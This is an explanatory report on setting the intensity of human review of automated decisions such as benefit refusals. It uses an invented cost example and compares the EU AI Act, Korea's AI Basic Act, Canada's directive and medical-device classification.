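# How much human review an automated decision should get when the cost of errors is uncertain

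## What does it mean to give a decision more or less human review?

In human review of an automated decision, a person checks what a computer system has decided or proposed, and can change it. Organisations use such systems to assess benefit claims, support medical diagnoses, screen job applicants and approve credit. Some of the outputs are wrong, and people can find some of the errors. But their time is expensive, and they work so much more slowly than software that checking every decision would use up much of the time automation saved. Someone therefore has to choose which decisions a person reviews, how closely, and when.

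American public programmes face this choice now. In Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, a programme named WISeR uses AI to evaluate requests for approval of certain medical services. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes delays, denials of care and reports of patient harm in records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued to get. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports complaints from Department of Veterans Affairs staff that a tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Complaints from campaigners and staff are decent evidence that errors get through, but working out how much checking would have been worth paying for requires numbers.

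### A running example

A hypothetical agency uses an AI system that proposes 1,000 benefit refusals a day. The refusals fall into three groups that differ in *error probability*, the chance that the automated decision in a given case is wrong.

| Refusals (invented) | Cases a day | Error probability | Expected wrongful refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| Less clear | 250 | 5% | 12.5 |
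| Doubtful | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.45% on average | 34.5 |

The last column is the number of cases multiplied by the probability of error. The doubtful group makes up 5% of the cases but 43% of the expected errors. The routine group still produces seven wrongful refusals a day, scattered among 693 correct ones.

Errors can be just as unevenly spread among real denials. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of denials of US unemployment benefit over ten years were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to the money under the law and the facts. In 2023, among denials for insufficient past earnings, the rate was about 6% where the state had not recalculated the claim and 56% where it had recalculated without applying its alternative rules on which months of earnings count. That second group made up 7% of these denials but, by the same arithmetic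 as in the table, more than a third of the improper ones. The figures cover state agencies' denials whether or not software had a part in them.

In the invented agency, a review costs 10 euros. Reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they see, a share called the *catch rate*. The *error cost* is the harm done by a wrong decision that nobody corrects, measured in the same units as the cost of a review. The agency knows only that the error cost of a wrongful refusal is somewhere between 200 and 2,000 euros. With no review, the expected harm is between 6,900 and 69,000 euros a day. Reviewing every decision would cost 10,000 euros a day, which is within that range.

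Together, these quantities determine the *break-even error probability*, above which a review saves more than it costs. They don't account for reviewers overturning correct decisions, because the catch rate covers only wrong ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. The example assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision.

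A *false positive* is a case where a system reports something that is not there, and a *false negative* is a case where it misses something that is. The agency's system looks for ineligible claims, so a wrongful refusal is a false positive and a payment to someone ineligible is a false negative. Reviewers who see only refusals will therefore never find a false negative, however carefully they work.

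### The dimensions of review intensity

*Review intensity* is how much checking decisions get. It includes the share of decisions reviewed, the time and number of people spent on each, and whether review comes before or after the decision takes effect. One of these can increase while another decreases. With a thousand minutes of staff time, an agency that has issued a thousand refusals can spend one minute on each, or twenty minutes on each of the fifty doubtful ones. A manager could truthfully describe the one-minute reviews as 100% human review.

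The share of decisions reviewed is the easiest dimension to write into a rule. Dinstein and Kim, writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, give the example of a customer-service chatbot, which may need only periodic oversight when it tells someone where to find a form but a person's involvement each time it approves a reimbursement.

Depth is harder to measure, because a reviewer can spend time on a case without examining it properly. The usual worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore ties effective review to observable conditions. The reviewer must have more time than a competent reviewer needs, and must record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. Organisations can also measure the catch rate directly by planting known faults among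 the cases and counting how many the reviewer finds.

Human review can also cover only part of a decision. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the assessment of about 3,400 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, into ten aspects. A language model scored every aspect, a selection rule picked some aspects for human judgement, and another model used the scores and human judgements together to predict each paper's final review score. The predictions were about as good as with full human review but used 20–30% of the human input. The method assumes the human judgements are correct, so the result is relevant to rationing reviewers' attention but doesn't show how often reviewers err.

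More than one person can check the same case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds, with a documented way of breaking ties. It also recommends a maximum workload for each shift, which protects the depth of each review when there is pressure to review a larger share of cases.

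*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws the sharpest distinction on timing. Under an approval requirement, nothing happens until a person acts, while under a veto window, the decision goes ahead unless a person stops it. The person's role differs in kind between the two, although an influential scale of automation levels puts them on neighbouring steps. If the agency's reviewers fall a day behind, an approval requirement makes claimants wait, whereas a veto window lets the refusal letters go out unread.

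Review can also come after a decision has taken effect. Baum and Laux say periodic checks of this sort correct the process, through retraining or new settings, when it is too late to stop the individual decision. A benefits agency can still reverse a refusal and pay the arrears, but the claimant will have gone without the money in the meantime. That is why the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the moment before an output takes effect as the most important for oversight.

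Sources use the common shorthand for these arrangements inconsistently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop", one who monitors and steps in on exceptions as "on the loop", and one who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance as "over the loop". It recommends layering the three by stakes, with individual approval for cases above a set value or involving vulnerable people. Baum and Laux, however, also use "on the loop" for periodic review. It is safer to say whether review happens before or after a decision takes effect.

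Sampling after the fact can combine very deep review with a very small share of decisions reviewed. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, states draw random samples of unemployment claims every week, including 150 denials a year of each of three types. Trained investigators then reconstruct each sampled claim from verified data. In the 2023 figures that O'Rourke gives, 7,469 sampled cases represented 1.43 million denials on grounds of past earnings, or roughly one in 190. This sampling yields error rates and points to systemic causes, but it leaves almost every wrongful denial uncorrected. The programme also samples payments, so it picks up errors in both directions. The EDPS likewise asks that audit samples include positive and negative outcomes, and it gives 10% as an illustrative sampling rate for decision logs.

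### Reviewing a system and reviewing a decision

People use "human oversight" for both scrutiny of a system and review of its individual decisions, which causes a lot of confusion. Before an agency switches a system on, someone can test it, inspect its documentation and decide whether it is fit for use. Once it is running, someone can review whether a particular claimant should be refused.

Gaube and colleagues show that people can review both individual decisions and the system itself after its release. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is reviewing a decision. A designer who watches for declining performance across many patients, and eventually retrains the model, is reviewing the system, as is a hospital compliance officer who orders retraining after reading patient reports.

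A *risk class* is a legal or administrative category that puts the same duties on every system placed in it. These duties mostly concern what the system's maker must test, document and build in before anyone relies on it. A class can also require that people be able to oversee the system in operation, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, but it cannot be used to decide which of a day's thousand refusals a caseworker should spend twenty minutes checking. Cost models address that choice by taking the system as given and comparing, case by case, the expected harm of leaving a decision alone with the cost of checking it.

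Better testing before release can lower the error probabilities in the table, but it does not replace review, which deals with the errors that remain. The EDPS insists that oversight cannot make up for bad design either. It says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into production until its operator has fixed the problem. On that view, a 30% error probability in the doubtful group might be a reason to stop the system from proposing any refusals in that group.

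*Deferral* means passing a case from the automated system to a person. The EDPS describes a welfare system that does this when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared, or when there are signs of undocumented hardship. In the same guidance, the EDPS warns against assuming that systems will defer unprompted. Many have no mechanism for it, even when they register high uncertainty.

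### What review intensity could depend on

Stakes are the obvious candidate for deciding how much review a decision gets. If two decisions are equally likely to be wrong, the one whose error would do more harm should get more review. The EDPS recommends a version of this idea, proportionality to risk, where "risk" covers the likelihood of harm as well as its size.

A second candidate is the model's uncertainty about the case at hand. This depends on *calibration*, which means that of the cases given a 5% error probability, 5% are wrong. The invented agency's numbers are calibrated by assumption, but real systems often produce a score that only looks like a probability. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, which differed in details such as the instructions and the output format.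 Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that flagged every output with a score below 0.99 for review flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Some of that spread probably comes from how Yorke extracted the score, since in some set-ups the model produced the relevant piece of text before its final answer. Still, an organisation that had adopted the rule without checking calibration would not have known whether it would send few outputs to review or many.

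*Review capacity* is the number of cases that reviewers can check at the required depth in a given period. When capacity is short, each case sent to a person makes others wait, so the downside of deferring a case depends on the state of the queue, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out. Overloaded reviewers may also check less carefully, and the reported review rate can stay at 100% even as they do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI agents outpacing the people who oversee them, and lists automation bias and fatigue from repeated approval requests among the ways scrutiny then declines.

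### Why error costs are uncertain

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government had to hold an evidentiary hearing before it stopped a worker's disability benefits. The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. These factors closely resemble error cost, error probability, catch rate and review cost. The Court held that a hearing beforehand was unnecessary, partly because the worker could get one later, with back payment if he won.

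Back payment does not undo all the harm, and the Court accepted that Eldridge had a plausible claim to damage that retroactive payments could not repair. O'Rourke describes such damage to workers wrongly refused unemployment benefits, who must find money for rent, electricity and food during an appeal. Some of these harms appear months after the refusal, when the agency has stopped following the case. Others, such as the strain on a family, have no market price. The Labor Department's report on denials does not estimate the benefits left unpaid. A 1998 pilot study put the loss at over 3% of all regular state benefits, counting only the money owed.

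The harm also differs between people. The Court reasoned that a disabled worker is likely to need the money less than a welfare recipient, because eligibility for disability benefits does not depend on financial need. That is a judgement about averages, and the same refusal can harm two claimants with identical files very differently if one has savings and the other is about to be evicted.

The organisation that chooses how much review a decision gets often does not bear the consequences of errors. In the US food-assistance programme SNAP, most states with payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to fund part of the benefits themselves, and the national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses cases for potential problems. Kevin Thompson, a finance executive interviewed in Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*,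 said that stricter verification could cut a state's spending by making benefits harder to get, even for people who qualify. A state that considered only its own budget might record a wrongful refusal as a saving.

The invented agency's range of 200 to 2,000 euros represents all of this. It runs from a claimant who appeals at once and lives on savings until the arrears arrive to one who falls behind on the rent. The case file may not show which kind of claimant has applied.

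## How do AI laws in the EU, Korea and Canada tie human review to risk?

An agency can find out what the law requires even if it doesn't know how much a wrongful refusal would harm a particular claimant, because the main AI rules apply to systems rather than individual cases. The EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making all sort systems into risk classes and require human oversight, among other duties, for the higher classes. But they treat the reviewer very differently. In the EU, adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. In Korea, a reviewer who really decides the cases can help keep a system out of the regulated category. In Canada, the class determines whether a person has to make the final decision.

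### Two routes into the EU's high-risk class

The AI Act has four levels of risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Below them are systems with transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and systems of minimal or no risk, which the Act does not regulate. The human oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems.

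*Article 6* of the EU's AI Act sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first, Article 6(1), covers a system that is a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Many medical devices qualify this way. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems that serve only convenience, service efficiency, quality control or similar purposes, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

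Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems and relies on Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves a specific use that the annex names.

One of those uses is evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits. The invented agency's system would therefore start out as high-risk, and the same duties would apply to the routine refusals, which have a 1% chance of error, and the doubtful ones, which have a 30% chance.

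In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the Commission calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it is high-risk under Article 6(2), subject to some exemptions. The intended purpose is the use that the *provider*, usually the organisation that develops the system, describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider classifies its own system before release, and national authorities supervise.

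If a provider presents a chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules. A *deployer*, the organisation that uses a system, can also become a provider. For example, an agency that set up an off-the-shelf chatbot to assess benefit claims could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to do the required testing and documentation.

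### Why a reviewer does not change the class

The agency's system would still be high-risk even if the agency promised that a caseworker would approve every refusal. The Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what a system is for, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The provider must ensure human oversight because the system is high-risk.

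That sounds absolute, but the law's own exemptions refer to human work and human review. Under Article 6(3), a provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class when the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system has to meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission illustrates in its draft:

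- It performs "a narrow procedural task". Sorting school applications by grade level can qualify, but labelling documents as more or less useful to the assessor probably doesn't.
- It improves "the result of a previously completed human activity". A tool that flags contradictions in a finished decision can qualify. One that comes up with a substantially different solution does not.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
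- It performs "a preparatory task". Showing a caseworker the relevant legal provisions can qualify, whereas recommending an outcome in the case does not.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling here means automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. A tool that judges whether claimants deserve a benefit may well profile them.

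The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, and it treats the list as exhaustive. A provider that meets one of them need not also show that the remaining risk is small. Conversely, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) infers that there is no general exemption for systems that happen to be low-risk. So evidence that a system's errors are rare or easy to correct does not by itself take the system out of the high-risk class. Legislators already had some general idea of error probability and error cost, the two quantities that matter most in a cost calculation, when they wrote the list, so these are factored in before anyone classifies a system.

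Human review matters most in the third condition. The Commission says "proper" review has to be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer should consider the system's result together with the factors behind the original human assessment, and the system should flag any discrepancy and give information about it. A system could be exempt if it is used as in the Commission's benefits example, where officials complete their eligibility checks, the system then compares the results with past patterns, and a person decides whether any deviation matters.

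In the invented agency, too, a caseworker and a machine both assess the claim, but in a different order. The agency's caseworker starts from the machine's proposal, while the official in the Commission's example has already finished an assessment without it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* made an order similar to the Commission's a condition of effective review.

The Commission reconciles the exemptions with its general rule by treating the type and degree of human involvement as evidence that can help show a system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement on finished work. This approach is mostly consistent, but it fits the third condition slightly awkwardly because the law requires review after the machine's output for that exemption to apply. "No effect" is therefore a good summary for systems that propose decisions, but a less good one for systems that check them.

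Small differences in what a hiring tool does can change whether it counts as high-risk. According to Data Protection Report, a system that drafts a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may count as narrowly procedural, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself does not. Software that extracts information from CVs can be exempt, but software that ranks candidates is high-risk. Hogan Lovells notes that a system used for decisions about the terms of a working relationship is high-risk if the human making the decision relies significantly on its output.

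A provider also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts that look harmless separately. If several components together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission would assess them as one system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

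The Commission's guidelines were apparently still a draft in early December 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no formal timetable for a final version. Even final guidelines would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What oversight the EU requires

*Article 14* is mainly a rule about design. Providers must build high-risk systems in such a way that people can oversee them effectively for as long as anyone uses them. A provider can meet this duty with measures built into the system, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people who oversee the system must be in a position to:

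- understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation,
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decline to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse the output", in any particular situation, and
- stop it, with a stop button or something similar.

The article comes closest to a general rule on how much review is needed when it says that oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It does not set a share of decisions to review, a review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The agency could have caseworkers approve every refusal, or it could review all the doubtful cases and a sample of the rest, and argue in either case that its oversight was commensurate. The power to override an output "in any particular situation" does favour some access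 to decisions before they take effect, because a person who sees only monthly error rates can't use that power in time. But the article does not say how many situations the person has to look at.

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because an override button is of little use to a junior caseworker who needs a manager's signature to reverse a refusal. "Support" could be read to include enough time, though the article sets no maximum caseload such as the EDPS recommends. Deployers may also organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An agency short of reviewers could therefore not cite a statutory workload limit when asking for a larger budget.

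Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains one numerical rule. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from bodily or behavioural characteristics without their active involvement, for example by matching faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the skills, training and authority for the job.

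Here the law fixes every dimension of review intensity except time. Two people must review each match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%, compared with 20% for one reviewer. But two people who look at the same blurred image, and know that the system has declared a match, are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Requiring them to work "separately" helps with one cause of shared mistakes, which is that the second reviewer might defer to the first.

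The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover a good part of its use. Article 26 separately sets a stricter rule for searches of recorded material. Police may not make a decision that legally harms someone based solely on the output of such a system.

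For everything else, no one has yet defined "commensurate". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The choice matters a lot because a checklist can show that the agency's caseworkers have been trained and can press a stop button, but only an experiment can show whether they notice wrongful refusals.

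Technical standards might settle some of this, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the official ones, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the others still in development. The Commission's guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers are also yet to come.

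The delay is one reason the EU postponed the duties themselves. Under the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in Annex I products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission's draft mentions a longer transition, until 2 August 2030, for existing systems meant for public authorities. A European benefits agency that now uses AI to propose refusals may have duties under data protection law, which the AI Act leaves untouched, but it does not yet have any under Article 14.

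### Korea: real human involvement counts towards the class

Korea moved faster than the EU. Its AI Basic Act and the accompanying decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Besides rules for generative AI and the largest models, the Act has a category called *high-impact AI*, which is roughly equivalent to the EU's high-risk class.

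A system has to pass two tests to get into the category. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, counts ten domains for the first of them:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- healthcare
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening
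- the operation of transport systems
- public-service decisions by state bodies
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add domains by decree. The domain depends on what an organisation uses the AI for, regardless of its industry, so a maker of car parts that screens job applicants with AI falls into the hiring domain. Because the law gives hiring and loans only as examples, Lee thinks promotion decisions and insurance underwriting could fall into the same domain.

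The second test is significance. According to Lee, the science ministry's guideline takes into account how extensively and severely a risk would affect people, how often it would arise, what would happen if the system malfunctioned, and how much a person is actually involved. Several of these factors look like parts of an expected-cost calculation. Frequency is related to error probability, and the consequences of a malfunction are related to error cost. But the guideline uses them to classify a system once, before release, and does not combine them into a threshold for individual cases.

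Lee compares two recruitment tools, one that corrects typing errors in CVs and one that scores and ranks applicants. Both are in the hiring domain, but the first only assists human judgement, while the second in effect determines who is rejected.

Human involvement is the factor that sets Korea apart from the EU. An agency whose caseworkers open the file, look at the evidence and often disagree with the machine can argue that its system is not high-impact. That argument is much weaker if caseworkers spend a minute on each refusal, even though a person signs the decision in both cases. Lee warns companies against relying on the defence that a human makes the final decision. If staff simply copy the AI's ranking, a name in the approval box is weak evidence that the AI's role is insignificant. A screen that offers only an approve button can even count against the company, because it leaves a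 record that the human involvement was a formality.

When the Act took effect, the government said no domestic service then qualified as high-impact. That left open how to treat scores that staff merely consult. In lending, Edaily's *AI가 내 주담대 심사한다면…어디까지 맡겨도 될까* (2026) reported in October on a proposal to specify how much of a mortgage decision AI may take over. The proposal considers the AI's actual influence on the loan decision and does not treat a person's final approval as sufficient. The same question arises in hiring, where recruiters who consult a ranking may depart from it often or never.

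An organisation could answer part of this question from its own records. If loan officers reverse one recommendation in ten after reading the file, their review is evidently affecting decisions. If they reverse none in ten thousand, either the system makes almost no errors or the officers aren't checking. To tell which, the organisation needs an independent measure of the system's errors, such as planted faults or a re-examined sample.

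It is also unclear who has to answer the question. The Act regulates businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at the same firm as Lee Keun-woo, explains that a company does not become a regulated operator merely because its staff use AI for internal work, such as summarising documents. This distinction is hard to apply to hiring scores, because a company uses the software internally but it affects people outside the company. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kim (2026) reported in November on criticism that the Act leaves it uncertain who must manage which AI systems, and that people lack a clear way to get redress when an AI acts by itself and causes an accident.

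Under Article 33 of the Act, an operator must check whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. Lee Keun-woo advises operators to keep a record even when they decide it is not, because they cannot otherwise prove that they checked. An operator in doubt can ask the ministry to confirm the classification. This can involve an expert committee, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

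Article 34 requires operators of systems that qualify to have a plan for managing risks, a way to explain the main criteria behind a result and the data used in training, and a plan for protecting users. They must publish contact details for whoever supervises the system. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, and documentation of the steps taken to ensure safety and trust.

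In Korea, human involvement therefore helps determine whether a system is high-impact, and is also required if it is. The slightly odd result is that a company whose staff really decide the cases may fall outside the category, and then Article 34 does not require it to keep them deciding. If the company later cuts the time they spend on each case, it weakens its argument for being outside the category. A company that relies on this argument would be wise to recheck its classification whenever staffing or workload changes.

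The duties already apply, but mistakes about them carry little financial risk for now. Asia Business Daily reported that the Korean government would suspend fines for at least a year while companies adapt, and Lee Keun-woo says the suspension extends to investigations.

### Canada: a score determines who decides

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and agencies, but not to private companies. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients or assist an officer in making them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision. As in the EU, a department can't avoid the rules just by adding a person at the end of the process.

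Before a system goes into use, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The questions cover the project's risks and measures that reduce them. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment covers effects on people's rights, health or well-being, and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. It also covers how long the effects last, how reversible they are, the context, and the risk associated with the data.

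The answers earn points. The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, falls into one of four ranges, and each range corresponds to an impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version in force in April 2024, attached these descriptions and requirements to the levels:

| Level | Score | Likely impact | Typical effects | Final decision |
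|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must decide |

At levels III and IV, people must also intervene at specific points before the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. The government revised the directive in June 2025, so departments should check these details against the current wording.

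Measures that reduce risk can lower a project's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for these measures, the tool takes 15% off the project's risk score. A project with an initial score of 55% would then drop from level III to level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Allowing staff to override the system earns some of these points. In that limited way, human review can influence the level in Canada too, and can help a project reach a level that doesn't require human review.

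Unlike most of these rules, Canada's instructions also cover missing information. In a 2024 version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they did not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about protective measures, because a department gets no credit for something it can't confirm, but not for questions about risk, where a department that doesn't know whether a wrong decision would be reversible gets the same points as one that knows the harm would be slight. When error costs are uncertain, the questionnaire can therefore produce a lower impact level, and less human review, than it would if the department knew more.

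If the invented agency wrongly refuses a claimant who can live on savings until the arrears arrive, the harm is reversible and short-term, which fits level II. If the claimant loses a home, the harm is hard to reverse and ongoing, which fits level III. The agency doesn't know how many claimants are in each position, but its whole system must have a single level. At level II, the system could issue all 1,000 refusals a day by itself. At level III, a person would have to decide every one, which would cost 10,000 euros a day if each decision took as much work as an ordinary review.

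The final-decision rule sets what share of cases a person decides and when, but not how thoroughly they review each case. Canada's table of requirements has no equivalent of the Korean guideline's question about how real the human involvement is, though at higher levels it requires more training for the staff who oversee the system.

### The three sets of rules side by side

If the invented agency promised careful human review, the effect would differ under each law. In the EU, the system would still be high-risk, and the agency would have to decide for itself how much review was "commensurate". In Korea, the promise could affect whether the system counted as high-impact, if the caseworkers kept it. In Canada, the agency would earn a few points for it on the questionnaire, and the resulting level would determine whether a person had to decide every refusal or none.

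| | EU: AI Act | Korea: AI Basic Act | Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules classify | AI systems, by the purpose their provider intends | AI that operators develop or use in products and services | Systems that make or support federal administrative decisions |
| Criteria | Product-safety route (Annex I) or listed uses (Annex III), with four narrow exemptions | Ten listed domains, then significance: reach, severity, frequency, consequences of malfunction, real human involvement | Questionnaire score, which gives one of four impact levels |
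| Review that follows | Oversight "commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context; two people for remote biometric matches, with exceptions | A mechanism for human intervention and supervision | Levels I and II: none required for individual decisions; levels III and IV: a person makes the final decision (2024 version) |
| Is human review an input to the class or a consequence of it? | A consequence; it matters to the class only as part of an exemption | Both | Mainly a consequence; the ability to override earns some points |

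## How do medical device classes treat the clinician's review?

Medical regulators sorted products into risk classes long before AI laws existed, and they give a clinician's review more weight than the EU's AI Act does. In the US, software that recommends a treatment can fall outside device regulation if a doctor can check the reasons for the recommendation. In the EU, software that contributes to a diagnosis can get a lower risk class than software that makes one. Both rules rely on a later check in a clinic that the regulator will probably never see.

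### What the US classes require before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, in three classes.

| US class | Risk | What the manufacturer must do before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Register, list the device and follow general rules on quality and labelling. Most class I devices need no FDA review. |
| II | Moderate | Meet the general rules and any special ones for that type of device, such as particular tests. Usually also show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one legally on the market, in a submission called a 510(k). |
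| III | High, including many devices that sustain life | Obtain premarket approval, for which the FDA examines evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. |

A device with no equivalent on the market starts in class III, but the manufacturer can ask the FDA to put it in class I or II through the De Novo procedure.

Medical devices can be in the same class whether or not a clinician interprets the images. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image, and the FDA put it in class II in 2018. Much of the software that helps radiologists read images but leaves the diagnosis to them is also in class II.

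### The IMDRF matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from several countries, dealt with the clinician's role more explicitly in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). This framework covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. It has no legal force of its own, but EU guidance on classifying software draws on it.

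The framework combines two factors. The first is the patient's condition:

- *Critical*: accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration.
- *Serious*: accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, such as biopsies, or timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm, but hours or minutes don't usually matter.
- *Non-serious*: accuracy is important but not critical, because the condition progresses slowly and needs only minor treatment.

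The second is the role of the software's information:

- *Treat or diagnose*: someone will use the information to act immediately or soon.
- *Drive clinical management*: the information helps with a diagnosis or treatment, or picks out early signs of disease, and so guides the next step.
- *Inform clinical management*: the information sets out options or brings data together, without triggering any action soon.

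Together they give four categories, of which IV has the highest potential impact on patients.

| Role of the information | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | I | I | II |
| Drive | I | II | III |
| Treat or diagnose | II | III | IV |

One of the IMDRF's examples is software that analyses brain images from patients with acute stroke to tell a blocked blood vessel from a bleed. The software is in category IV because acute stroke is a critical condition and doctors will use the result to choose the treatment, which makes the software's role "treat or diagnose".

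In another example, software analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat. The IMDRF classes this condition as serious rather than critical because treatment is not normally urgent. The software is in category II because it aids the diagnosis, which counts as driving clinical management. If it made the diagnosis itself, it would be in category III.

Two of the IMDRF's skin cancer examples show the effect of the second factor most clearly. Software that determines whether a lesion is malignant is in category IV. Software that photographs a lesion and tracks its growth, adding to the information a clinician already uses to make the diagnosis, is in category III. The disease and the harm from missing it are the same in both examples, but the category IV software determines more of the decision and leaves less to the clinician.

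The first factor roughly corresponds to the error cost in the invented benefits agency example. The second is a rough guess about how many of the software's errors its user will miss. Neither factor measures how often the software is wrong.

The first factor also partly reflects whether the user can review the software's recommendation. The IMDRF describes serious conditions as ones where the user has time to detect an erroneous recommendation, and warns that urgency in critical conditions can affect the user's ability to reflect. It also treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without specialist support.

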